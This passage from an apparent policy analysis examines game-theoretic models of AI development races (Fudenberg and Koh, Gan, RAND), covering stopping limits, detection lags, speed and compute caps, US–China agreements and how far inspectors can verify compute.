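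Adding up the hazard along the way gives a 22 percent chance of disaster by the first limit and 78 percent by the second. Fudenberg and Koh also find a floor below which the frontier never stops. When γ is 1, this floor is about 1.91, and the chance of disaster by that point is 44 percent. So even two fully rational companies that can see everything face a 44 to 78 percent chance of disaster.

Both companies would prefer to stop earlier. If they could commit to stopping together, their shares would stay equal, and they would gain only from the growth of the prize. Their best common stopping point would be 1.01, no matter how strong the rivalry. A ceiling can therefore still help when monitoring is perfect. In this example, perfect monitoring alone can leave the frontier at 3.47, where the risk is 78 percent. An enforced ceiling on capability at 1.01 would cut the risk to 22 percent and leave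 both companies better off.

### When news travels slowly

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that there is a random delay, the detection lag, before a company learns that its rival has stopped. A company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. The first company to stop is at a disadvantage until its rival finds out, because it falls behind while still facing the hazard from the rival's work.

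If each company takes long enough to notice that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and a disaster is certain. Each company continues because its rival would probably not notice a stop in time. Equilibria in which both stop can also exist under the same conditions, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

In their numerical example, the hazard is so high that both companies would be best off if both stopped immediately. If the unit of time is a year, a disaster would come after one year of racing on average. A company's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent a year, and the company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. For each company, stopping together is worth 10 times its current annual profit, racing forever is worth 1.18 times, and stopping while its rival never stops is worth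 0.74 times.

With these numbers, the never-stopping equilibrium appears only when the average lag exceeds 15 years. Stopping together is worth so much more than racing that even a 6 percent chance of the rival noticing before a disaster justifies stopping first. If a race is very dangerous and the companies trust each other to be rational, even quite poor monitoring would rule out an endless race.

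Both companies may hold out for a while before stopping, because each would rather be the second to stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under some conditions on profits and risk, if detection is fast enough, the frontier overshoots the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection lag. Halving a short lag therefore roughly halves the maximum overshoot.

### Three zones of trust

Companies may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company is either rational or "crazy", and that a crazy company never stops. A real company could rationally behave the same way if it believed that the danger was negligible.

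They find three zones of trust, where trust is the probability that a company assigns to its rival being rational. With the same numbers and an average detection lag of two years, the zones are:

- Below about 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, two equilibria exist. Rational companies may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop.
- Above 17 percent, a company would find it worthwhile to stop first if it thought a rational rival was likely to hold out forever. In any equilibrium, this limits the chance that two rational companies never stop. At 50 percent trust, that chance is at most 4.4 percent.

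These thresholds are low because the example's hazard is extreme. A new calculation with the same formulas lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.55 a year, only slightly higher than the gain from a company's own progress. Every equilibrium is then a race to disaster unless trust exceeds about 44 percent. Companies need more trust when the danger is moderate because they gain less by stopping together and lose more if the rival carries on.

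Shortening the detection lag can make the outcome worse at first, and better only once the lag is much shorter. Suppose trust is about 8 percent and the hazard is 1 again. If the average lag is longer than 2.3 years, rational companies can coordinate by stopping at the same moment. If the lag falls to one year, a company does better to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, because the wait is short enough to be worth the risk. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the lag falls below about seven months, stopping first becomes attractive, because a rational rival will soon find out and follow.

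A regulator shouldn't make too much of this effect. In this example it occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, or between about 53 and 57 percent with the milder hazard of 0.55. Outside those narrow ranges, faster detection doesn't pass through a stage in which racing is the only equilibrium. But the effect suggests that monitoring should come with some agreement about who stops first, or about a date on which everyone stops and what happens to a company that waits.

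### Adjustable speeds

An AI company that pauses can usually start again, so in their second paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let companies choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. They also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. This threshold rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard stays the same or increases with distance, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

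A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's, so β has a different meaning here than in the score contest. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying at the safety threshold once they reach it. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, there are three possibilities.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
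- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The paper states the result for equilibria in which companies respond only to current capabilities and safety threshold. It also covers hazards that rise with distance by converting them into an equivalent constant hazard.

The cutoffs come from comparing growth with the hazard. A company that races instead of pacing adds capability faster by 1 − g. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If this exceeds the hazard, both are better off racing together, so better monitoring won't help. Neither wants to slow down, even if the rest of the world wants them to, because in the model the companies care only about losing their own profits.

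In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing but may not achieve it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company has a small lead and its rival always races. If the leader slowed to the safety threshold until the rival caught up and then resumed racing, its payoff would be 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it never slowed down. It would gain a short period of safety but lose its lead. The leader would slow down if it expected its rival to pace as well after catching up, so the companies' expectations of each other determine the outcome.

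In this model, greater danger, more patience and faster progress in safety all make restraint easier. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as development.

### Hidden models

If capabilities stay hidden for a fixed lag, L, before deployment, a company could race for that long without its rival knowing. It would have a lead of L × (1 − g) when the rival found out, and the rival couldn't close the gap even if it started racing too.

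If the hazard is low, the companies won't pace themselves whether or not they can hide models. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long models stay hidden. In between, they can sustain it only if hidden models are discovered soon enough.

How short depends heavily on the hazard. One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With those values, but a constant hazard above the threshold, both outcomes are possible when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1. By a new calculation, if the hazard is 0.6, pacing fails once a company can hide enough progress to raise its own profits by about 19 percent. If the hazard is 0.9, pacing fails only once a company can hide enough to more than triple its profits.

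Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator. This supports the first of Amodei's three steps. However, their model assumes that a hidden capability causes no danger and earns no profit until deployment. A company that uses a hidden AI system to speed up its own research gets some benefit immediately, and perhaps creates some of the danger then too. In that case, their model probably understates how much hidden progress matters.

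### What a speed limit would do

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies pay nothing to develop their technology, so there is no research budget to cap. But the second model can show what a limit on the speed of development would do. The results below are inferred from that model, and the paper does not report them.

If nobody can develop faster than a speed c, and c is at or below g, then a frontier that starts at or below the safety threshold can never rise above it. As long as the limit holds, both companies can go as fast as it allows without creating any danger, so neither needs to trust the other.

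If c is between g and 1, a company gains less ground by racing. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs fall to (c − g)(α − β) and (c − g)α. The table uses the same values as before, with safety advancing at half speed.

| Hazard above the threshold | No speed limit | Limit of 0.75 | Limit of 0.5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | Racing or pacing | No danger |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only | No danger |
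| 1.2 | Pacing only | Pacing only | No danger |

A limit that is too high to guarantee safety can still help companies restrain themselves. With a hazard of 0.6 and no limit, the companies might race because each expects the other to. At the same hazard, a limit of 0.75 means racing is no longer an equilibrium. With a hazard of 0.4, that limit makes pacing possible but doesn't ensure it.

If the frontier is already above the safety threshold, limiting its growth to g, the rate at which safety advances, isn't enough because the gap never shrinks. If the frontier is one unit ahead and g is 0.5, a limit of 0.4 would close the gap in 10 units of time, and a full pause would close it in 2.

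A compute cap limits the speed of AI development only indirectly. Gan's figures for the AI Futures Project's floors imply that a company would at first progress at 32 to 45 percent of its former pace. This would be slow enough if safety advanced at half of full speed, but nobody has measured that rate, g, and it may not be constant. The company's pace would also rise again as it bought more chips and found better algorithms, so a regulator would have to keep tightening the cap to hold the pace constant.

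A cap wouldn't achieve even this if nobody could observe compliance. If companies can secretly exceed c, their real maximum speed is still 1, and the cutoffs stay where they were. A company that obeyed the cap would fall behind a hidden violator by 1 − c per unit of time, which is more than it would lose by pacing at a g above c. A company that suspected its rival of cheating would have the same reason to race as it had before the cap.

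However, a cap can make monitoring easier. An inspector can count chips and measure electricity more easily than judge how capable an unreleased model is or how fast a research team is progressing. A ceiling on compute gives inspectors a number to check, though they would still have to find any hidden data centres, which is harder between states than within one country. The importance of monitoring is therefore one reason to choose a cap that inspectors can verify, even if another rule would limit progress more precisely.

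### Two companies, a known danger and free research

Both papers study two companies, but the AI industry has more. Fudenberg and Koh argue that the stopping limit in *Racing to Ruin* holds for any number of companies under perfect observation. Each company that stops knows that the rest will see it stop, and the last one left also prefers to stop.

Larger groups are harder to trust because the shared hazard remains if even one company never stops. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 90 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that all four are is about 66 percent, assuming their attitudes are independent. If it thinks each is 50 percent likely, the chance is about 6 percent. The exact thresholds for five companies would differ from those for two, but mutual restraint among five would clearly require much more trust in each rival.

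Both papers also assume that companies know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose both companies in the score contest, with γ at 1, think the hazard is half its true size. Their stopping limit rises from 3.47 to 5.20, and the true chance of disaster by that point rises from 78 to 97 percent. They could have perfect monitoring and complete trust and still stop far too late. Shared evidence about the danger may therefore matter as much as evidence about rivals, particularly if the most optimistic company is also one of the leaders.

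The outcome also depends on whether the hazard persists after development stops, and *Racing to Ruin* assumes that it doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing technology stayed dangerous forever, companies would respond to how fast the hazard was growing instead of how high it was. A severe but constant hazard would give them no reason to stop, since they would face it either way. Raising it further could prolong the race, because companies that already expect to lose everything have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh's second model avoids this problem by letting safety research catch up with existing capabilities, which some people would call optimistic.

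The assumption that research is free probably makes restraint look harder than it is. Suppose that in the speed model, full speed costs a company 20 percent of its profits and half speed costs 10 percent. With the table's values, both companies then prefer joint pacing to joint racing once the hazard exceeds about 0.22, rather than 0.5. A charge on research would have the same effect, even if companies could still pay it and go faster.

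## A cap that binds only one country

A government can enforce a cap on companies within its borders, but foreign rivals remain free to go faster. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has repeatedly warned that such rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In September, two days after Amodei and other AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026).

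Donald Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s untenable strategy for AI* lists three prominent opponents of regulation: David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia. Their camp argues that people exaggerate the existential risks and that hasty rules would leave America behind China.

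In its strongest form, the objection applies even if AI is as dangerous as the cap's supporters fear. Chinese developers are only months behind, so if American companies stopped, Chinese ones would soon reach the same capabilities, perhaps with less care. The cap would cause only a short delay, and the United States would lose its say over how the technology develops and some of its means of defence.

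Supporters of a cap can reply that a leader has time to slow down, or that both countries could slow down together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the first argument. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Like the AI Futures Project, ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to have less to copy if the leader slows down. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

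### Catching a leader that has stopped

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much time a lead provides. His follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × capability gap

The last term is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy, and it covers the last stretch mostly through its own research. If that research runs at a constant speed, the follower draws level after

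catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Then u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13 percent a month. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. The figures change slightly in Gan's full model, where research accelerates as compute grows and models improve. In that model, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

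Gan based these figures on assumptions rather than data. He took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and derived the 81 percent from them. With the simpler formula and the same catch-up time, an eight-month lead would put diffusion's share at 58 percent, and a four-month lead would put it at 94 percent.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead permanently if it progresses at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone. In Gan's calibration, this takes about 0.86 percent of the leader's compute, compared with the 50 percent it uses for research at full speed. The leader would therefore stay ahead under the AI Futures Project's cap of 5 percent. But its lead would shrink, and when it was smallest, the follower would need only 4.5 months to catch up if the leader halted.

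### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Staying ahead doesn't guarantee that the world is safer. Gan compares several rules the leader could follow while the follower races, and counts a catastrophe caused by either country. In his main version, the danger from both countries ends when either builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because it uses that AI to stop the other's programme.

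| Leader's policy while the follower races | Global risk | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Global risk if the danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

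Without a follower, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the rule on older models would lower it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, both rules make a catastrophe more likely than if the leader had gone at full speed.

The effect of a cap that binds only one country depends on when it slows the leader down. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the second half of his capability scale, which a leader at full speed crosses in about three months. A risk ceiling holds the leader back there, where monthly risk is highest. The follower, which learns about safety half as fast, then has time to reach the same dangerous capabilities. A cap on the share of compute used for research spreads the delay over the whole period, including when both countries' models are still fairly weak.

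The AI Futures Project prefers a risk ceiling to a share cap, which makes sense for a single country, but in Gan's results the share cap does better when a rival keeps racing. This supports part of the foreign-rival objection, though not its conclusion that a country should never restrain itself alone. In his main version, a share cap with a safety minimum roughly halves global risk without any foreign cooperation.

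Much of that benefit depends on the leader being able to end the follower's danger. If the danger continues until both countries finish, racing at full speed carries a 99 percent risk of disaster, and the same share cap lowers it only to 86 percent. The ceiling no longer looks worse than racing, but only because racing is almost certain to end in disaster.

### The agreement game

A leader that pauses alone has to resume within 12 months or lose its lead, but two countries that pause together can wait longer because the gap between them doesn't change. In Gan's main version, a joint 12-month pause with continued safety research lowers the global risk to 27 percent, barely below the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. A 24-month joint pause lowers it to 7 percent, and a 36-month joint pause lowers it to 2.3 percent.

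Each country could still gain by advancing in secret. Gan represents this with a game in which each government values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. It expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2, so the payoffs are:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
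- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Advancing in secret without an answer from the rival: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Waiting while the rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that advances secretly gets a payoff of 3.2 if inspectors don't catch it in time. If they do, its rival resumes advancing and both get 1.0. Cheating on average matches the 2.5 from cooperation if it succeeds 68 percent of the time, so inspectors must catch at least 32 percent of secret advances in time to remove the incentive to cheat.

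The time available is the response window, which runs from the start of a secret advance until an answer would come too late. When the follower cheats, Gan sets the window equal to its catch-up time, less any months the leader needs to restart. For inspectors who would detect a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, the 32 percent requirement becomes

m × response window ≥ 0.383

Monitoring at that rate costs each country 27 × m. Each country gains 1.5 when both pause instead of racing, and neither will pay more than that for monitoring, so m can't exceed 0.0556. Adequate monitoring is therefore worth its cost only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

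### Why the window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, which is more than the 6.89 months this test requires, so the agreement passes. The capability gap then stays fixed, but companies keep adding chips, which doubles research capacity every year in Gan's model. A secret programme that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, and the agreement begins to fail the test at month 18.9.

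| Terms of the agreement | Catch-up time needed (months) | Cooperation lasts until month |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk that remains after a 36-month joint pause by about a third. He applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a shorter window is enough.

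At half the monitoring cost, catch-up time never falls to the 3.45 months at which cooperation would fail. From month 31.8, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of the 36-month pause, and Gan's game stops applying.

The dates come from chosen inputs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The dates are also very sensitive to those inputs. For example, if the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't start at the baseline monitoring cost.

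The game's risks are also milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the simulation's risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Six months of safety research reduce the danger enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation then lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If racing is much less dangerous, the agreement is worth too little to justify monitoring it. When the risk from full-speed development is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation ends almost immediately.

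Even with the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To lower that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the two countries would need six times as much monitoring. Each would lose about 5.2 from monitoring at that level, so neither would agree to it for a gain of 1.5.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat. In his calibration, however, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still reach the final milestone first. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains much less by cheating, which favours the agreement.

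### Limiting chips or their use

Growing compute shrinks the window, so it matters whether an agreement limits the number of chips or only how companies use them. A limit on research use, such as a 5 percent share or a ban on large training runs, lets companies keep adding chips to serve customers. Any of those chips could later go into a secret research programme.

A limit on the total stock of chips in both countries would stop that growth. According to a new calculation with Gan's equation, a follower with fixed compute would need about 15 months to catch the halted leader, whether it started on the first day of the pause or two years later, so its window would stay well above the required 6.89 months.

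Capping the stock of chips would be expensive, because companies couldn't expand their services as demand grew. It also wouldn't stop progress completely, since researchers could still find better algorithms and use them in a secret programme. An agreement that let the stock grow could instead tighten its inspections every few months or set an earlier end date.

A leader acting alone can also lengthen the follower's catch-up time. In Gan's calibration, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip export controls aim to do, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, for example through better security at the leader's labs, raises it to 14.9 months.

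### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a much simpler model of the rivalry. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half.

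If the rival stays at the baseline pace, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, accelerating alone adds 20 to a country's expected winnings. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each ends up with 50, although both would have had 60 at the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate as long as the other doesn't. But if one does, the other loses nothing more by joining in, because each country loses c whether one or both accelerate. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, and the countries have to coordinate to avoid it.

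The same inequality applies if only one country caps itself at the baseline pace. If c is 10, its rival accelerates, as opponents of national caps predict, and expects 70 to the capped country's 30. If c is 30, the rival expects 50 from accelerating and 60 from staying at the baseline pace, so the cap is enough to end the race without a treaty. The foreign-rival objection therefore depends on how dangerous the rival's government thinks speed is, and it is weak if Beijing fears uncontrolled AI more than it values being first.

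Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the danger the same way and have equal prospects, so their model has no leader who can run out of time. They call for verification but don't include its cost, which determines how long cooperation lasts in Gan's model. In a version where countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, the threat of a permanent race can keep both at the baseline pace. This works best if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and a cautious pace brings greater benefits than racing in the meantime. Each country must also be able to detect when the other accelerates.

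### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

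Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

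The terms announced so far neither limit compute or research nor provide for inspections. An incident channel could help with accidents, but a government advancing in secret would be unlikely to use it to disclose its progress. Even for accidents, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, the policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. That fits Gan's finding that agreements are harder between closer rivals.

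Competition over chips continued during the talks. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that, days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued a rule to restrict Chinese companies' access to American AI chips in data centres in five other countries.

### How far inspectors can verify compute

A joint pause would need much more than a hotline, including the chip counts and audits in the AI Futures Project's plan. The largest sites would be the easiest to find, because a data centre with several hundred thousand AI chips uses as much electricity as a city. Satellite images and power records can reveal such a site even without its owner's help.

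Counting every chip is harder. Sales records from the few companies that make advanced chips give inspectors a starting point but don't show where the chips end up. The United States is still struggling with smuggling and with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, even though the companies that design the chips are American and subject to its laws.

It is even harder for outsiders to tell what the chips are doing, because a data center looks much the same whether its chips are used to train a model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to internal records, which may be poor, as Anthropic's rough estimate of its safety share suggests. Researchers have proposed chips that log their computations in a form outsiders could check, but no arms-control agreement yet depends on such records.

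A secret programme might also be small. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is equivalent to what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce. If the leader had a million H100 chips and used half of them for research, about 8,600 would be enough for the secret programme. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 12 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can supply. The 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose would be far harder to police, because 16 H100s fit in two servers.

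Gan counts the resources that inspections use but not the security risk they create. He cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a new model may also learn how its owner's models work or where the site is vulnerable. In Gan's main example, the agreement could not start if monitoring cost about 74 percent more than he assumes, and governments might well consider the security risk greater than that extra cost.

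## What AI developers know and believe about their rivals

Inspections would be unnecessary if rivals already knew enough about each other. Contest theory and the pacing models both depend on assumptions about what each side knows and believes. The four most important are that developers know the range of their rivals' strengths, that their progress is private and independent, that they think rivals might be willing to stop, and that they notice and respond to each other's restraint. The evidence on all four comes mostly from press reports and companies' statements about themselves.

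### Do developers know how strong their rivals could be?

In the auction models where a cap lowers average spending, a company knows how strong its rivals tend to be, but not how strong any particular rival is. AI companies have plenty of information for estimating their rivals' strength. Anyone can test a released model on public benchmarks or pay to use it. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest data centres from satellite images and building permits, which can reveal a site months before its chips start running.

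Developers also learn a good deal about their rivals from leaks and gossip. One January 2026 issue of the weekly newsletter Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, reported that Meta's new research group had delivered its first models internally and that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion. It also reported that Anthropic had cut its forecast gross margin from 50 to 40 percent because running its models cost more than expected. According to the same issue, an engineer had left xAI days after revealing on a podcast that the company used temporary carnival permits to speed up its Memphis data centre.

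Researchers also move between companies, and they remember which approaches failed even if they take no files with them. The same issue mentions a new start-up whose founders came from Anthropic, Google and xAI. A researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI left Anthropic in September 2026, complaining that AI firms put competition before safety, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

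Even so, the ranking of companies keeps surprising people. Outsiders can see roughly how much a company puts into its research, but they can't tell how good the resulting models will be. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors so much that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. At Davos a year later, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, the editor of *The Economist* recalled that people had still thought Google DeepMind was behind OpenAI when R1 appeared. By the time she spoke, OpenAI had declared a "code red". Meta had plenty of chips, yet its chief technology officer called its Llama 4 model a disappointment.

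Rivals may not have been as surprised as investors. DeepSeek had described the model underlying R1 in a technical report a month earlier, and Amodei argued at the time that its cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Hassabis said at Davos that he had always been very confident Google would get back to the top, but a statement made in hindsight is weak evidence of what he believed earlier.

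A new calculation with the two-developer example tests how wrong developers would have to be about their rivals for the error to matter. Values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but both developers now share a mistaken belief about the highest value a rival could have. The table gives average spending per developer.

| Highest value developers expect in a rival | No cap | Cap of 0.25 | Cap of 0.10 |
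|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.135 | 0.081 |

The looser cap, 0.25, has no effect if developers underestimate their rivals, because none of them would have spent more than that anyway. If developers overestimate their rivals, the same cap raises average spending by more than 60 percent. For example, a developer with a value of 0.6 that imagines rivals with values of up to 2 spends 0.09 without a cap, because it expects to win 30 percent of the time. Under the cap, it spends the full 0.25, because that lets it tie with even the strongest rival it imagines, and it expects to win about 62 percent of the time.

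This is Che and Gale's discouragement effect again, except that the strong rival exists only in developers' beliefs. The cap of 0.25 raises average spending once developers overestimate the top of the range by more than a sixth, while the cap of 0.10 does so only if they overestimate it by a factor of more than two.

In an auction, a company that overestimates its rivals gives up. The American officials who overestimated Soviet missile forces instead built more missiles of their own. If AI companies behave like those officials, overestimating rivals doesn't discourage them, so a cap would have no discouragement to undo, and the third row of the table is too pessimistic.

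AI companies probably know who their serious rivals are and roughly what each can spend, but they are unlikely to know the top of the range to within a sixth. This weakens the prediction that moderate caps lower average spending. The effect of a tight cap depends much less on what developers believe, since most of them spend exactly what it allows.

### Is progress private and independent?

Companies keep some progress private, at least for a while. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers written by a model it hadn't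 released, so competitors could read the papers but couldn't test the model.

Fudenberg and Koh built their analysis of hidden models around this gap, citing a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on companies' internal use of AI agents. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, six weeks of secrecy makes pacing only slightly harder, at least at an ordinary rate of progress.

A new calculation using Fudenberg and Koh's formula for a constant hazard assumes that a company's own full-speed development raises its profits at a rate of 40 percent a year, while its rival's lowers them at 30 percent. It also assumes that safety advances at half of full speed and that the companies discount the future at 15 percent a year. If the companies can see all of each other's progress, they can sustain pacing once the hazard above the safety threshold reaches 5 percent a year. The required hazard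 rises to 5.2 percent if they can hide six weeks of progress, and to 6.5 percent if they can hide a year.

Hiding the same six weeks of progress would matter more if AI greatly sped up its own development. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, those six weeks would contain more than a year of progress at today's rates, and the required hazard would rise by about a third. So secrecy is a modest obstacle to pacing today, but it could become a serious one when people most want to slow down.

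Faster disclosure would make it possible for companies to choose pacing, the better outcome, but wouldn't guarantee it. In the version of the model with hidden progress, joint racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag before companies learn of their rivals' progress.

The assumption that developers' progress is independent is much less plausible than the assumption that it is private. At Davos, Hassabis spoke of a "self-improvement loop that we're all working on". Amodei thought models might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within 6 to 12 months. If the loop works at one company, it will probably work at others, because they use similar methods and buy many of the same chips. Hassabis thought hardware and slow experiments might limit the loop, and those limits would apply to every company.

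The same setback can also affect several developers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI, while testing its own defences in September, found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much common web software depends on. Any other developer that used Brotli might have needed the same repair.

The companies still interpret the evidence differently. Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, while Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything in one or two years. They reached these estimates from overlapping evidence, much like the rivals Chen studied, who have related clues about the prize.

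A cap should work better than the standard model predicts if developers' prospects rise and fall together and they all know it. In the extreme case, the two developers in the example always value the prize equally and both know it. Without a cap, they together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average, which comes to 0.25 each instead of 0.167. A cap of 0.25 cuts average spending by a quarter, to about 0.19 each, which is twice the proportional cut it achieves when values are independent.

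Chen's finding that a fairly high cap can increase competition applies to the middle case, where each company sees only its own clue. AI companies seem to be in this position. That weakens the claim that any cap lowers average spending, mainly when the cap is loose.

### Do rivals believe each other willing to stop?

Unlike the results about spending in auctions, the pacing models apply only if someone wants a slowdown. In the examples from Fudenberg and Koh's first paper, a company had to believe there was at least a 9 percent chance, or 44 percent in a milder case, that its rival was the kind that would ever stop.

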